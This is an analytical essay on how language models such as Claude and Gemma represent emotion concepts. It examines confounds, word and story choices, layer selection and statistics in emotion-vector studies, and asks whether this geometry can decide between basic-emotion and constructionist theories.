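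The result depends heavily on the baseline. For the same model, weaker embeddings that correlated at .34 with people and .60 with the model would leave a partial correlation of .53. Researchers who want to show that the layers add something should therefore use the strongest static baseline available, built from the same texts as the model.

Hollowell released both the static vectors and those from layer 31, so a real version of this calculation needs only human similarity ratings for enough of the same words. Kwon and colleagues' ratings would be a good start. Doing the calculation separately for pleasant and unpleasant emotions would keep valence from accounting for most of the share attributed to the layers.

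### Is co-occurrence a confound at all?

A language model like base Gemma learns from text alone, so in a broad sense its whole emotion geometry comes from word statistics. The objection matters only as the narrower claim that a text's vocabulary, without order or context, is enough to produce this geometry. The static baseline suggests that this is true of most of the distances in Gemma, but probably not of how its deeper layers represent arousal.

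Whether word co-occurrence is a confound depends on the claim. Co-occurrence may be how a model learns that fear is close to dread, and the match with human judgments would still be real. It becomes a confound when a researcher credits the match to computation in the deeper layers. That claim requires the model's geometry to match human judgments beyond what co-occurrence predicts, which a partial correlation can test.

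Word co-occurrence is also a confound for anyone using the model as independent evidence about human emotion. The people who rated words for Russell and Shaver had learned how English speakers use those words, and so had the models. Their ratings and the models' geometry could therefore match even if the feelings had a different structure. Human data collected without emotion words, such as the odd-one-out judgments of videos that Du and colleagues gathered, would be less vulnerable to this, provided that the researcher also removes what static embeddings of the videos' captions can predict.

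## How far do the chosen emotion words and texts decide the result?

The choice of words and texts determines much of the result. In one set of experiments, the size of a model's largest emotion axis depended almost entirely on who had written the stories and hardly at all on which model processed them. Arousal can be fairly clear with one set of stories and barely detectable with another. Valence appears with nearly every word list and set of texts, but a study can miss it by examining the wrong layer.

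### What is on the lists

In the toy map of joy, calm, fear and sadness, dropping joy and calm leaves arousal with all the variance. How lopsided does a list have to be before arousal comes first? On that map, valence is ±2 and arousal is ±1. If a share p of the words are pleasant, and activated and calm words are equally common in both groups, the variances are

valence: 16p(1 − p), arousal: 1.

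Valence remains the first principal component until fewer than 7% of the words are pleasant. In Gemma 2 27B, where the first component has about twice the variance of the second, the same reasoning gives a threshold of roughly 15%. On the 171-word list, 78 emotions (46%) are on the pleasant side, so ordinary changes to the mix shouldn't displace valence, though limiting the list to a narrow range of valence could. Arousal is more sensitive to the choice of words, since a small change to the list can mix Gemma's second and third components.

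PCA gives every word equal weight, so near-synonyms also affect the result. Suppose anger, fear and joy are equally different from one another. With one word for each, the map has two equal axes. If the researcher adds nine synonyms for anger, the first axis runs from anger to everything else and explains 71% of the variance, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's list has many groups of near-synonyms, including "angry", "enraged", "furious", "irate", "mad" and "outraged"; "grateful" and "thankful"; and "hope" and "hopeful". It also includes words that describe a trait or a predicament at least as much as an emotion, such as "stubborn", "greedy", "docile" and "trapped".

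The 27 GoEmotions labels were chosen under nearly the opposite policy. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) wanted to cover the emotions people express on Reddit and those psychologists had found in faces, voices and videos, but they also tried to limit overlap, because raters find similar labels hard to tell apart. One of the researchers was Alan Cowen, who had also worked on Cowen and Keltner's 27 dimensions. The list has 12 positive, 11 negative and 4 ambiguous labels. It has no pair as close as "afraid" and "scared", so a study that uses it will tend to find emotions more spread out than one that uses the 171 words.

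Hollowell traced the negative tilt of Gemma's map to the word list. Emotions sat a median of only .05 standard deviations to the positive side of where human valence ratings predicted. The conclusion seems right, but the method partly guarantees it. A fitted regression line leaves gaps that average zero, so the test could detect a few emotions placed much too far toward the negative end, but not a uniform shift. A uniform shift wouldn't show in the vectors anyway, because they measure each emotion relative to the list's average.

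### Two models, two sets of stories

Van der Ben and colleagues deliberately varied the texts. Two small instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, using a prompt much like Anthropic's. Both models then read both sets of 1,539 stories. The researchers extracted emotion vectors much as Anthropic had, using 40 neutral texts for the cleanup, and correlated the first two principal components at every layer with ratings from Mohammad's 2018 lexicon.

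The table shows the best correlation at any layer, with the layer in parentheses, and the correlation about two-thirds of the way through the model, where Anthropic measured Claude.

| Reader | Writer | Best valence | Best arousal | Valence at two-thirds | Arousal at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | .72 (23) | .21 (1) | .69 | .09 |
| Apertus | Gemma | .76 (31) | .45 (26) | .57 | .22 |
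| Gemma | Apertus | .79 (13) | .20 (40) | .02 | .16 |
| Gemma | Gemma | .83 (16) | .43 (36) | .10 | .25 |

(The paper's summary gives slightly lower arousal peaks in two cases, .17 for Apertus on its own stories and .41 for Gemma on its own.)

The best valence correlations are high whichever model wrote the stories. The best arousal correlations are about twice as high with Gemma's stories as with Apertus's. This is true even when Apertus is the reader, so the difference isn't simply that each model does best with its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily signs of arousal, but they didn't check this. Gemma's stories were also shorter, averaging about 144 words compared with about 215 for Apertus's, so greater length doesn't explain the higher correlations.

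The low peak correlations with arousal may be little more than noise. With around 170 rated words, a true correlation of zero has a standard error of about .08, so the highest of 40 unrelated layers would reach about .18 by chance. Neighboring layers are closely related, which lowers that figure, but .20 and .21 are still low for the highest value across layers, and Apertus's .21 comes from its first layer. Valence peaks above .7 are too high to be explained by chance in this way.

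It is less certain that the difference between the two sets reflects how the two models write in general. Each set contains only one sample of nine stories per emotion. If stories vary independently, averages over nine are more than 11 times as noisy as averages over the 1,200 in the Claude study. Nine stories can also cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so an emotion's vector may partly represent its topics. Both models read the same stories, so their agreement doesn't show that another nine from Gemma would work equally well. A second batch from each model that wrote the stories would settle this with little extra work.

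The choice of layer matters just as much. If van der Ben and colleagues had fixed the layer in advance at two-thirds depth, they would have reported that valence failed to replicate in Gemma-4-E4B. The valence correlation falls sharply between layers 16 and 17 with both sets of stories, from .75 to .13 with one and from .83 to .14 with the other, so the choice of stories doesn't explain the drop. A study that used layer 16 would have reached the opposite conclusion about this model from a study that used layer 28.

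### Whose map is it?

When one model reads stories written by another, the resulting emotion map may partly reflect how the writer portrays each emotion, such as how it depicts resentment in a story about a resentful tenant. In Anthropic's study, Claude read its own stories. Hollowell kept Claude as the writer when testing Gemma, so that differences in writing wouldn't be mistaken for differences between readers. This is reasonable for comparing readers, but the two models may agree because they read stories by the same writer.

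Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, provide the best evidence on this. They used Ekman's six emotions and three models that process both text and images. Three other sets of vectors came from stories by three different writers, and four came from images: two collections of real faces, plus synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes. For the stories, the first component's share of the variance was:

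| Writer of the stories | Qwen3-VL reads | InternVL3.5 reads | Ministral-3 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 30.7% | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.2% | 37.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 40.2% | 40.6% | 41.6% |

Changing the writer moves the share by about 10 percentage points, compared with at most 1.4 for changing the reader. Ministral-3 also fits this pattern, although its emotion vectors point in directions almost unrelated to those in Qwen3-VL.

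One of the most striking results in Hollowell's replication is that the first component explains nearly the same share of variance in Gemma as in Claude. The two studies used the same word list, prompt and writer, so if the share depends mainly on the stories, we should expect this match. It would then be weak evidence about whether Claude and Gemma would arrange emotions alike when given different texts.

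Across all seven sources, the distances among the emotions correlated at a median of .95 when two models used the same source, and .66 when one model used two different sources. RAF-DB, a collection of faces, causes much of that drop. Its vectors put disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, and its median correlation with the other sources is .04. Without it, the median between sources is .75, still well below .95. These measurements are coarse because six emotions give only 15 distances.

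Xing and colleagues also found that valence was more stable than arousal. The first component's median correlation with Russell and Mehrabian's valence ratings was .90, and the second component's median correlation with their arousal ratings was .58. But a correlation of .58 across six emotions has a 95% interval from about −.44 to .95, so any single arousal result here is weak evidence. The pattern across many sources is more informative, and it agrees with van der Ben and colleagues' results.

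Emotion vectors from different sources can have similar effects on a model even when the vectors themselves differ. In Xing and colleagues' models, the vectors from stories and from images had cosine similarities of only .15 to .31 for the same emotion, yet adding either kind changed how a model interpreted a face by a similar amount. Hollowell also cites work by Maheswaran and Desarkar, who found that emotion vectors from different datasets could replace one another with little loss. So showing that vectors are interchangeable doesn't establish that the distances among them are stable.

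Model-written stories may also favor stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion, as Anthropic's researchers warn. Their request for physical sensations and body language in the prompt encourages this. A model following the prompt will give frightened characters racing hearts and sad ones heavy limbs, which indicate a character's level of arousal as much as fear or sadness. The prompt gives it little reason to write about someone who is furious but civil. Models also tend to treat emotions as more distinct than people do, so their stories probably exaggerate the distances between emotions.

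### Human-written comments

Text written by people avoids this problem, but its labels are noisier. Demszky and colleagues gave each Reddit comment to three raters, all native English speakers from India, and added two more raters if no two of the first three agreed. The raters did not see the surrounding conversation. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. Agreement was lowest for grief and nervousness and highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement.

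The kind of labeling error matters. If raters mislabel comments at random, every emotion's average moves toward the overall average, which shortens the vectors but hardly changes their directions. Mix-ups between neighbors do more damage. Suppose the true vectors for annoyance and anger are perpendicular and equally long, and a fifth of the comments under each label belong to the other. The measured vectors are then

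.8a + .2b and .2a + .8b,

and their cosine similarity is .47 instead of 0. Noisy human labels therefore make similar emotions look closer than they are, while stereotyped stories make them look further apart. If a study used both kinds of text and the model's map fell in much the same place, that would be fairly strong evidence that neither bias matters much.

GoEmotions isn't a natural sample of human emotion either, because Demszky and colleagues removed offensive comments and used an early emotion classifier to make the mix of sentiments and emotions more even. Admiration is still 30 times as common as grief, so if a study uses every comment, its grief vector will be about 5.5 times as noisy as its admiration vector.

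### Pooling, cleanup and precision

The texts also limit how researchers can average activations. GoEmotions comments are 3 to 30 tokens long, so Anthropic's rule of averaging from the 50th token onward can't apply to them. Sun and colleagues used the last token of each comment. Choi and Weber averaged over the sequence, and their prompts contained the list of possible labels in random order. If the average covered the whole prompt, the 28 labels would make up at least 70% of the combined label and comment tokens for a typical 12-token comment. Label tokens that come after the comment can carry information about it, but averaging over them is quite different from averaging over a story.

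The cleanup with neutral text slightly raises the arousal correlation at Gemma 2's layer 31 but lowers it from .28 to .18 in the static embeddings. The cleanup therefore accounts for part of the gap between the embeddings and layer 31, though most of the gap remains without it.

The most alarming numbers about analysis choices come from Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*. Jeong gave twelve small models the same short passages about 21 categories (20 emotions and neutral), and compared the models' tables of similarities by rank correlation. With one fixed method, the instruction-tuned models from five families agreed at .74 to .92. A sixth model, Gemma-3 1B, agreed less well. For two of the models, Jeong then changed the method:

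| What differed between the two versions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight settings for generating text | .019 | .033 |
| Model reads passages or writes its own text | .091 | .355 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while writing | .215 | .527 |
| Reading with 16-bit numbers or writing with 8-bit | .409 | .325 |

Hollowell cites the first row as evidence that implementation choices can reduce agreement between studies to about .02–.03. The figures are accurate, but they compare two of Jeong's own procedures, not two published studies. The procedures also differed in eight settings at once, including the prompts, text length, layer, token position and baseline. One used 50 generated samples per emotion, and the other used one prompt and one sample. A vector from one token of one randomly generated text must be very noisy, so it might correlate weakly even with a second run of the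 same procedure. Jeong doesn't report a repeat run, which would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

In the Mistral column, two versions that differed in both method and precision agreed better (.409) than versions that differed in only one (.091 and .215). If each difference reduced agreement separately, combining them should reduce it further, which suggests that something else also affects agreement. The first three rows all involve the version in which the model generates text using 16-bit numbers, and the last row doesn't. That version may have produced unreliable vectors for Mistral.

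Another reason the third row is a poor measure of the effect of numerical precision is that the texts differ as well as the precision. When a model writes its own text, a small rounding difference can change one word, and every later word may then differ. Hollowell avoided this problem by running Gemma on the same stories at 16-bit and 32-bit precision, and the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least .99998. That test didn't include 8-bit precision, which could be tested by giving an 8-bit model the same fixed passages.

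Jeong's most useful result may be the high agreement between models under a fixed method, but it has the same weakness as the match between Claude and Gemma. All the models processed the same passages, so their agreement reflects both the passages and what the models have in common.

### Forty-five words from the 1970s

The human side of the comparison has its own sampling error. The headline correlations for Claude and Gemma 2 rest on only 45 words from Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings, which came from 300 people. To find the 95% interval for a correlation r across n words, one can convert it to

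z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert back. For Claude's valence correlation of .81, z is 1.127 and the margin is .302, so the interval runs from .68 to .89.

That interval includes Gemma 2's .72 and all four of van der Ben and colleagues' best valence correlations, so none of these is clear evidence that a model represents valence better or worse than Claude. The interval for Claude's arousal correlation of .66 is .45 to .80, and its lower end roughly matches the .45 that Apertus achieved with Gemma's stories. Sampling error can't explain the arousal peaks near .2 with Apertus's stories, or the near-zero valence correlations at two-thirds depth in Gemma-4-E4B.

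Hollowell treats the gap between .81 and .72 as indistinguishable from chance, but this may understate the evidence for a difference. Both models were tested on the same 45 words, so much of the luck in which words were included would affect both equally. A test that accounts for this overlap would give p ≈ .03 if the two models' positions for those words correlated at .9, and p ≈ .12 if they correlated at .8. Anyone with Claude's 45 positions could run the test, but Anthropic published them only as a plot.

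The choice of ratings can matter more than the choice of model. Switching from the 1977 ratings to Warriner and colleagues' 2013 ratings lowers Gemma 2's arousal correlation by .17, more than any difference between Gemma 2 and Claude. All of these ratings are in English, and Korean speakers judge the similarity of emotions somewhat differently. A high score therefore measures a match with English speakers' concepts rather than with human emotion in general.

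### What should a study fix in advance?

Hollowell's replication is a good starting point. It took the layer, the averaging rule and the cleanup threshold from Anthropic's study before seeing any results, but it set no numerical thresholds for success, and it used one writer. A stronger study would settle these things before extracting any vectors:

- **The words.** Choose them from human ratings so that they cover valence and arousal evenly, with a limit on near-synonyms. Then repeat the analysis on random subsets, to find out which axes survive.
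- **The texts.** Use at least two model writers and one set of human-written stories, with the same topics for every emotion. Split each set in half and report how well the two halves agree, since no comparison between models can be trusted beyond that.
- **The analysis.** Name one layer, one averaging rule and one cleanup method for the main result. Report the other layers too, but don't let the best of 40 stand in for the chosen one.
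- **The human ratings.** Name one list as the main benchmark and use the same words for every model. Distinguishing .81 from .72 in separate samples, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 330 words for each model, nearly twice the length of Anthropic's list. A paired comparison would need fewer.
- **The criterion.** State what would count as failure, such as an arousal correlation below .4 with any of the writers.

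## Can this geometry settle the dispute between basic-emotion and constructionist theories?

Emotion geometry can't settle this dispute by itself. Under either theory, a model trained on human writing should learn a human-like arrangement of emotion concepts, so finding one gives little reason to prefer one theory over the other. Models could still help, mainly if researchers control a model's training data or use its geometry to measure word meaning in studies of people.

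### What the two camps disagree about

The two sides mainly disagree about whether each basic emotion has its own signature in the body and brain. Basic-emotion theorists think it does, because they believe evolution shaped each one for a function. *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025) reports that these theorists agree on at least five basic emotions, Ekman's six without surprise. Constructionists think the brain's main job is to regulate the body, and that it makes each emotion by interpreting bodily sensations with learned concepts, so they expect no fixed signature for any category.

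The evidence on bodily and neural signatures is mixed. Van Heijst and colleagues report that studies have found no specific pattern of autonomic activity (such as heart rate and sweating) for anger as a whole, but have found specific patterns for some subtypes, such as anger in self-defense. Some meta-analyses of brain imaging found distinct but overlapping patterns for different basic emotions. Another, by the constructionist Kristen Lindquist and colleagues, found that fear, disgust, anger and sadness were not specific to single brain regions. Basic-emotion researchers have since stopped looking for single regions, so the disagreement is now about patterns spread across many regions.

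The camps also disagree about language. Basic-emotion theorists think words mostly communicate emotions that exist already. In *The role of language in emotion*, constructionists describe words as the "glue" that holds together otherwise dissimilar instances of anger or fear. One experiment that van Heijst and colleagues review doesn't fit this claim well. American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States, and they learned no better when given labels as feedback. Still, adults who already know hundreds of emotion words may need labels less than small children do.

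Van Heijst and colleagues propose reconciling the two sides by using basic-emotion theories to explain emotion and constructionism to explain feeling. Barrett and colleagues reject this proposal in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025), arguing that dividing emotion into physical states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory.

### The argument from a model without a body

The constructionist argument from language models goes roughly like this:

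1. A text-only model has no heartbeat, hormones or face.
2. It nevertheless arranges emotion concepts much as people do.
3. Language therefore carries enough information for a learner to acquire that arrangement.
4. People could therefore distinguish emotion concepts without a dedicated biological mechanism for each one.
5. Language probably helps to create the categories in people, too.

The first three steps are well supported, at least for the coarse features of the map. The fourth follows as a claim about what is possible. The fifth needs separate evidence, because people might acquire the same concepts from their bodies, from language, or from both.

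The most direct experiment is in *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, by Li, Su and colleagues, including Lindquist. They used RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill in missing words. For each of the 27 GoEmotions labels, they kept the model's weights fixed and trained an artificial prompt that got the model to classify Reddit comments as expressing that emotion or not. Accuracy ranged from 68% for realization to 96% for gratitude.

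The researchers compared each artificial neuron's responses with people's ratings of the emotions on 14 attributes: valence, arousal, similarity to six facial expressions, and six appraisals. For each attribute, they set the best-matching neurons to zero and tested the model again. Accuracy fell more than when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. The effect was significant for every attribute except similarity to a disgusted face and "self-relativity".

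This is reasonable evidence that the model uses what it has learned about emotion concepts, but random neurons are a weak control because many of them may hardly respond to emotion prompts. A fairer control would be to silence neurons that respond just as strongly but don't track the attribute. The prompts were also trained on comments with human labels, so the model's success didn't come only from ordinary text.

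Li and colleagues also compared the model with 61 people's judgments of how similar the emotions were. The attributes that were most important in the model tended to be the ones that best explained the human judgments (r = .47). This is the highest correlation from seven settings, and with only 14 attributes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.08 to .80. Arousal had no detectable weight in the human judgments, perhaps because the GoEmotions labels include almost no calm emotions.

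*Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* also interprets agreement between models' and people's ratings of emotional pictures in constructionist terms. But in the constructionist account given in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026), emotions arise when conceptual knowledge combines with sensory information and sensations inside the body, so a text-only model could have at most the conceptual ingredient. Li and colleagues accept this limit and say their results can't show whether feelings are rooted in language.

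Emotion has been compared with color, which people blind from birth understand reasonably well from language. A blind person can learn that orange is closer to red than to blue. But the color space of sighted people depends heavily on the receptors in their eyes, so being able to learn these relations from language doesn't mean that language created them. The comparison seems to fit the basic-emotion view at least as well as the constructionist one.

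### The basic-emotion reply

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and either theory could explain the emotion categories in that text. If people have basic emotions, their stories will contain threats followed by fear and flight, and insults followed by anger and shouting. A model could learn the resulting categories without having the biology behind them. If people instead construct emotions from learned concepts, their stories will follow those concepts, and the model will learn them in the same way.

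How much the map should change someone's mind depends on

odds after = odds before × P(map | basic emotions) / P(map | constructed emotions).

If a human-like map is 90% likely to appear under both basic-emotion and constructionist theories, finding one in a language model doesn't favor either theory. Only features of the map that one theory predicts much more strongly than the other would help settle the dispute.

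The reply also prevents basic-emotion theorists from using clean clusters in a model as evidence for biological categories, because English speakers could have learned those categories from one another and written accordingly.

A map of emotion concepts is also different from a map of emotional episodes. Someone who has never been on a boat can know that seasickness is more like nausea than like a headache. An episode of fear happens to one person at one time, perhaps with a racing heart and an urge to run. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the same distinction for models and notes that the strongest evidence so far concerns emotion concepts rather than complete emotions.

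### Do people's ratings have the same problem?

Personality researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that when people rate someone's behavior from memory, the ratings reflect which words have similar meanings more than which behaviors occurred together. In seven studies, they compared correlations among behaviors that observers recorded immediately, correlations among later ratings from memory, and similarities in meaning (summarized in Romer and Revelle, 1984, *Personality Traits*).

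| Tables compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings from memory and word meaning | .75 |
| Recorded behavior and word meaning | .26 |
| Recorded behavior and ratings from memory | About .25 |

If we control for word meaning, the correlation between recorded behavior and ratings from memory falls to about .09, though this estimate is rough because it uses averages across studies. On this evidence, the ratings provide very little information about behavior beyond what the words' meanings already provide.

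Romer and Revelle think the recording method caused much of this. Observers typically gave a 1 to the most salient behavior and a 0 to all the others. Suppose there are eight kinds of behavior, arranged in a ring, and each occurs once. Any two kinds then correlate at −1/7, about −.14, even neighbors such as dominance and extraversion, whose true correlation on the ring is .71. If observers instead rate each act on every category from −2 to 2, neighbors correlate at about .67. In Romer and Revelle's own experiment, the apparent distortion occurred with the all-or-nothing coding. With graded ratings, meaning influenced memory only through how people had first described the behavior.

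The same uncertainty applies to emotion. The words "dread" and "fear" might have similar meanings because the feelings are alike, or people might report that the feelings are alike because the words are so similar. In *Feelings or Words?* (2004), Barrett examined why some people's reports of their emotions focus more on valence and others' more on arousal. Three studies found some link between this difference and how people organize emotion language, but the results were also consistent with the reports reflecting the feelings themselves.

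A language model is in a worse position than Shweder and D'Andrade's raters because it learned about behavior only from descriptions. Comparing its geometry with people's ratings leaves out a third set of data, on the emotional episodes themselves.

### What do different languages have in common?

If emotion words name the same biological categories everywhere, languages should group them in similar ways. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, using 2,474 languages from 20 families. They looked at colexification, where a language uses one word for two concepts. Persian, for example, uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa uses *dard* for grief and anxiety. For each language family, they built a network of 24 emotion concepts, linked the concepts that shared words, and divided the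 network into groups.

The emotion groups differed a lot between language families, with an average agreement of .09 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance. Agreement rose to .22 when the researchers kept only comparisons in which some groups matched better than chance. Anxiety was close to fear in Tai-Kadai languages but closer to grief and regret in Austroasiatic ones. Anger was close to envy in Nakh-Daghestanian languages, and to hate, "bad" and "proud" in Austronesian ones.

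These results fit constructionism better, but a low ARI doesn't rule out shared biology. The same method gave an ARI of only .35 for color concepts, although most people have the same three types of color receptor. Emotion is clearly more variable than color on this measure. It is harder to tell how much of that variation comes from culture, because two concepts can share a word for historical reasons and dictionaries don't record every use.

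Language families that were geographically closer grouped emotions slightly more alike (r = −.26 between distance and agreement). Jackson and colleagues count this as support for constructionism. But neighboring languages borrow words from each other, and languages with a recent common ancestor inherit the same words, so we would expect some link to geography under almost any theory.

Despite the variation, valence best predicted the groups in 13 of the 19 families that the researchers could analyze, and activation (their term for arousal) did in the other six. Removing valence from the statistical model worsened its fit by an average of 324 points, compared with 209 for activation and between 7 and 36 for approach, certainty, dominance and sociality. This is good evidence for valence as a shared dimension, but weaker evidence for activation. The analysis measured how well each dimension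 distinguished groups of emotions from five neutral words, such as "ordinary" and "impartial", so activation could have done well partly by separating emotional words from unemotional ones.

Constructionists predicted that all languages would share the dimensions of valence and activation, since they think both reflect basic regulation of the body. Basic-emotion theorists can accept this too, because fear is unpleasant and high in activation whether or not it has its own neural circuit. The shared dimensions therefore don't distinguish between the theories nearly as well as the finer groupings do.

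### Are Claude's emotion vectors too consistent?

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compare Claude's emotion vectors with human brains. Anthropic found a distinct, consistent representation for each emotion concept. In people, brain activity during an emotion varies between individuals and between occasions, because the brain assembles the emotion anew each time. They conclude that a consistent fear vector looks more like learned knowledge about the meaning of fear than like a flexible emotional process. (Their other main argument, that emotions reorganize attention, speed and motivation, concerns whether Claude has emotions, not how its concepts are arranged.)

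Their conclusion is probably right and close to Anthropic's own. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as representations of concepts, stress that these may work very differently from human emotions, and found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in Claude's activations. But the contrast with the brain is unfair, because averaging 1,200 stories always produces one vector for fear, however much the stories differ.

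Suppose each fear story's activation, measured from the average story, is a shared fear vector plus a random deviation with 50 times the squared length. The expected cosine similarity between two individual fear stories is then about

1 / (1 + 50) ≈ .02.

If we split the 1,200 stories in half and average each half, the similarity between the two averages is about

1 / (1 + 50/600) ≈ .92.

A very consistent vector can therefore come from stories whose activations have almost nothing in common.

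Constructionists make the same complaint about brain research. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed scans of five people who had watched 2,196 emotional videos. The original study had averaged other people's ratings of the videos, selected the parts of the brain that those ratings predicted best, and preset the number of clusters at 27. The reanalysis instead used each person's scans to determine the number, which ranged from 11 to 14. The resulting clusters shared almost no information with the emotion ratings (about .014 on a scale from 0 to 1).

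That result supports Westlin and colleagues' warning about methods more than it supports constructionism. Their clusters shared just as little information with ratings of affect and appraisal (.002) and with 73 features of the videos' content (.026), so it is unclear what the clusters represent. Westlin and colleagues also emphasize that clusters from different people overlapped by only 7.3% on average. If overlap means the share of one cluster's videos that fall in another, that average has to be between 7% and 9% with 11 to 14 clusters, even if everyone's clusters match perfectly.

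The contrast also treats differences between individuals unevenly, because a study of one model contains none. The nearest equivalent is a comparison of several models, and Xing and colleagues found that two of their models had emotion vectors in almost unrelated directions, although the distances among the emotions agreed closely. If we looked for one fear pattern in the same place in every model, as researchers have done with brains, we wouldn't find one either.

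The brain's response to an emotion word is a closer human match for an emotion vector. *More than labels* (Lee and Satpute, 2024) found that activity in widely distributed brain areas, including areas that process bodily sensation, distinguished between emotion words. Goldenberg and Gross cite this study as evidence that emotion representations are distributed and variable. But the study also shows that human brains, like Claude's vectors, carry information that distinguishes emotion concepts.

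Models' representations of single texts also look variable. Iyer and colleagues found that comments with the same emotion label usually fell into different clusters. A fair comparison would calculate, for both individual stories and individual brain scans, how much more alike two instances of fear are than an instance of fear and an instance of another unpleasant emotion. If this difference were far larger for the stories, the contrast Goldenberg and Gross draw would hold.

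### What would each theory rule out?

| Observation | Basic-emotion theory | Constructionist theory |
|---|---|---|
| A text-trained model has a human-like emotion map | Allows it | Allows it |
| An English model has tight groups with gaps | Allows it | Allows it, if English speakers have learned those categories |
| An English model has a continuum | Allows it, since concepts can blend even if mechanisms don't | Allows it |
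| Models of unrelated languages sort emotional scenes into the same few groups | Expects it | Finds it hard to explain |
| Those groups follow each language's vocabulary | Finds it awkward | Expects it |
| Fear has the same bodily or neural pattern in all people and situations | Expects it | Rules it out |

Nearly all the evidence from models so far belongs in the first three rows, including Hollowell's finding that Gemma's emotion representations have tight cores without clear gaps between them. None of it strictly contradicts either theory. Evidence for the last row would settle the dispute, but it can only come from data on people.

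### Experiments that could help

Barenholtz removed emotion words from the test texts, but not from the text the model learned from. Averages of static word embeddings were enough to pick the correct emotion out of 12 for 41–51% of stories that never named it, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. On Reddit comments, excluding every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the score by only about .01, from .79–.82 to .78–.81, where .5 is chance. But the embeddings were trained on ordinary text, which is full of emotion words, so "funeral" and "tears" could have become associated partly through "grief". The vectors for the 12 emotion words alone were enough to identify the emotion in 28–33% of the stories.

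A stricter experiment would train two models from scratch. The first model's corpus would exclude every sentence that contains an emotion word. The second's would exclude the same number of sentences on the same topics, but only ones without emotion words. If emotion categories depend on emotion words, the first model should still separate pleasant stories from unpleasant ones but should confuse fear with anger or sadness more often than the second.

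If the categories survived, emotion words would not be necessary for learning them from text. Constructionists could still reply that the writers had emotion concepts in mind when they chose what to describe. If the categories didn't survive, basic-emotion theorists could reply that people can also learn from their bodies, which the model doesn't have. The experiment would address only the part of the dispute about what emotion words contribute to learning.

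Comparing languages is more promising. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023) used models trained on Wikipedia articles in 35 languages. Abstract meanings varied more between languages than concrete ones did, and the differences grew with geographical, environmental and cultural distance. Emotion concepts are fairly abstract, so their arrangement probably varies too, but this result is about vocabulary in general.

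*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* built separate maps of 26 emotion categories in English and in Chinese, and found valence and arousal in the resulting geometry. That agrees with Jackson and colleagues' results, but a model trained on both languages can apply one map to both. Kwon and colleagues' results suggest this happens, since GPT-4o and Claude stayed closer to English speakers' judgments even when they answered in Korean. Each model in the experiment should therefore learn from a single language.

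Thai and Vietnamese would be a good pair to compare. Thai is a Tai-Kadai language and Vietnamese an Austroasiatic one, so if each follows its family, anxiety should be closer to fear in Thai and closer to grief in Vietnamese. After checking this with speakers, researchers could give a Thai model and a Vietnamese model translations of the same scenes, with no emotion words in them. If the scenes about anxiety were closer to fear in the Thai model and closer to grief in the Vietnamese one, each language's vocabulary would seem to shape more than the use of its labels. If the scenes fell in the same places in both models, the shared structure would have to come from the events or from how people everywhere describe them. Basic-emotion theorists would expect that result, though shared human situations could also produce it.

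The strongest test would use a language model only to measure word meaning. Over several weeks, volunteers would wear sensors for heart rate and sweating, record what they were doing, and rate every emotion on a graded scale whenever the sensors detected a change. Researchers would first group the bodily recordings without using the ratings, to avoid the problem that Westlin and colleagues describe. They would then check whether the groups matched emotions, whether they were the same across people, and whether any match remained after controlling for the model's similarities between emotion words. Stable groups for fear and anger that word meaning couldn't predict would favor basic-emotion theory, while groups that were reliable within each person but differed between people and situations would favor constructionism.
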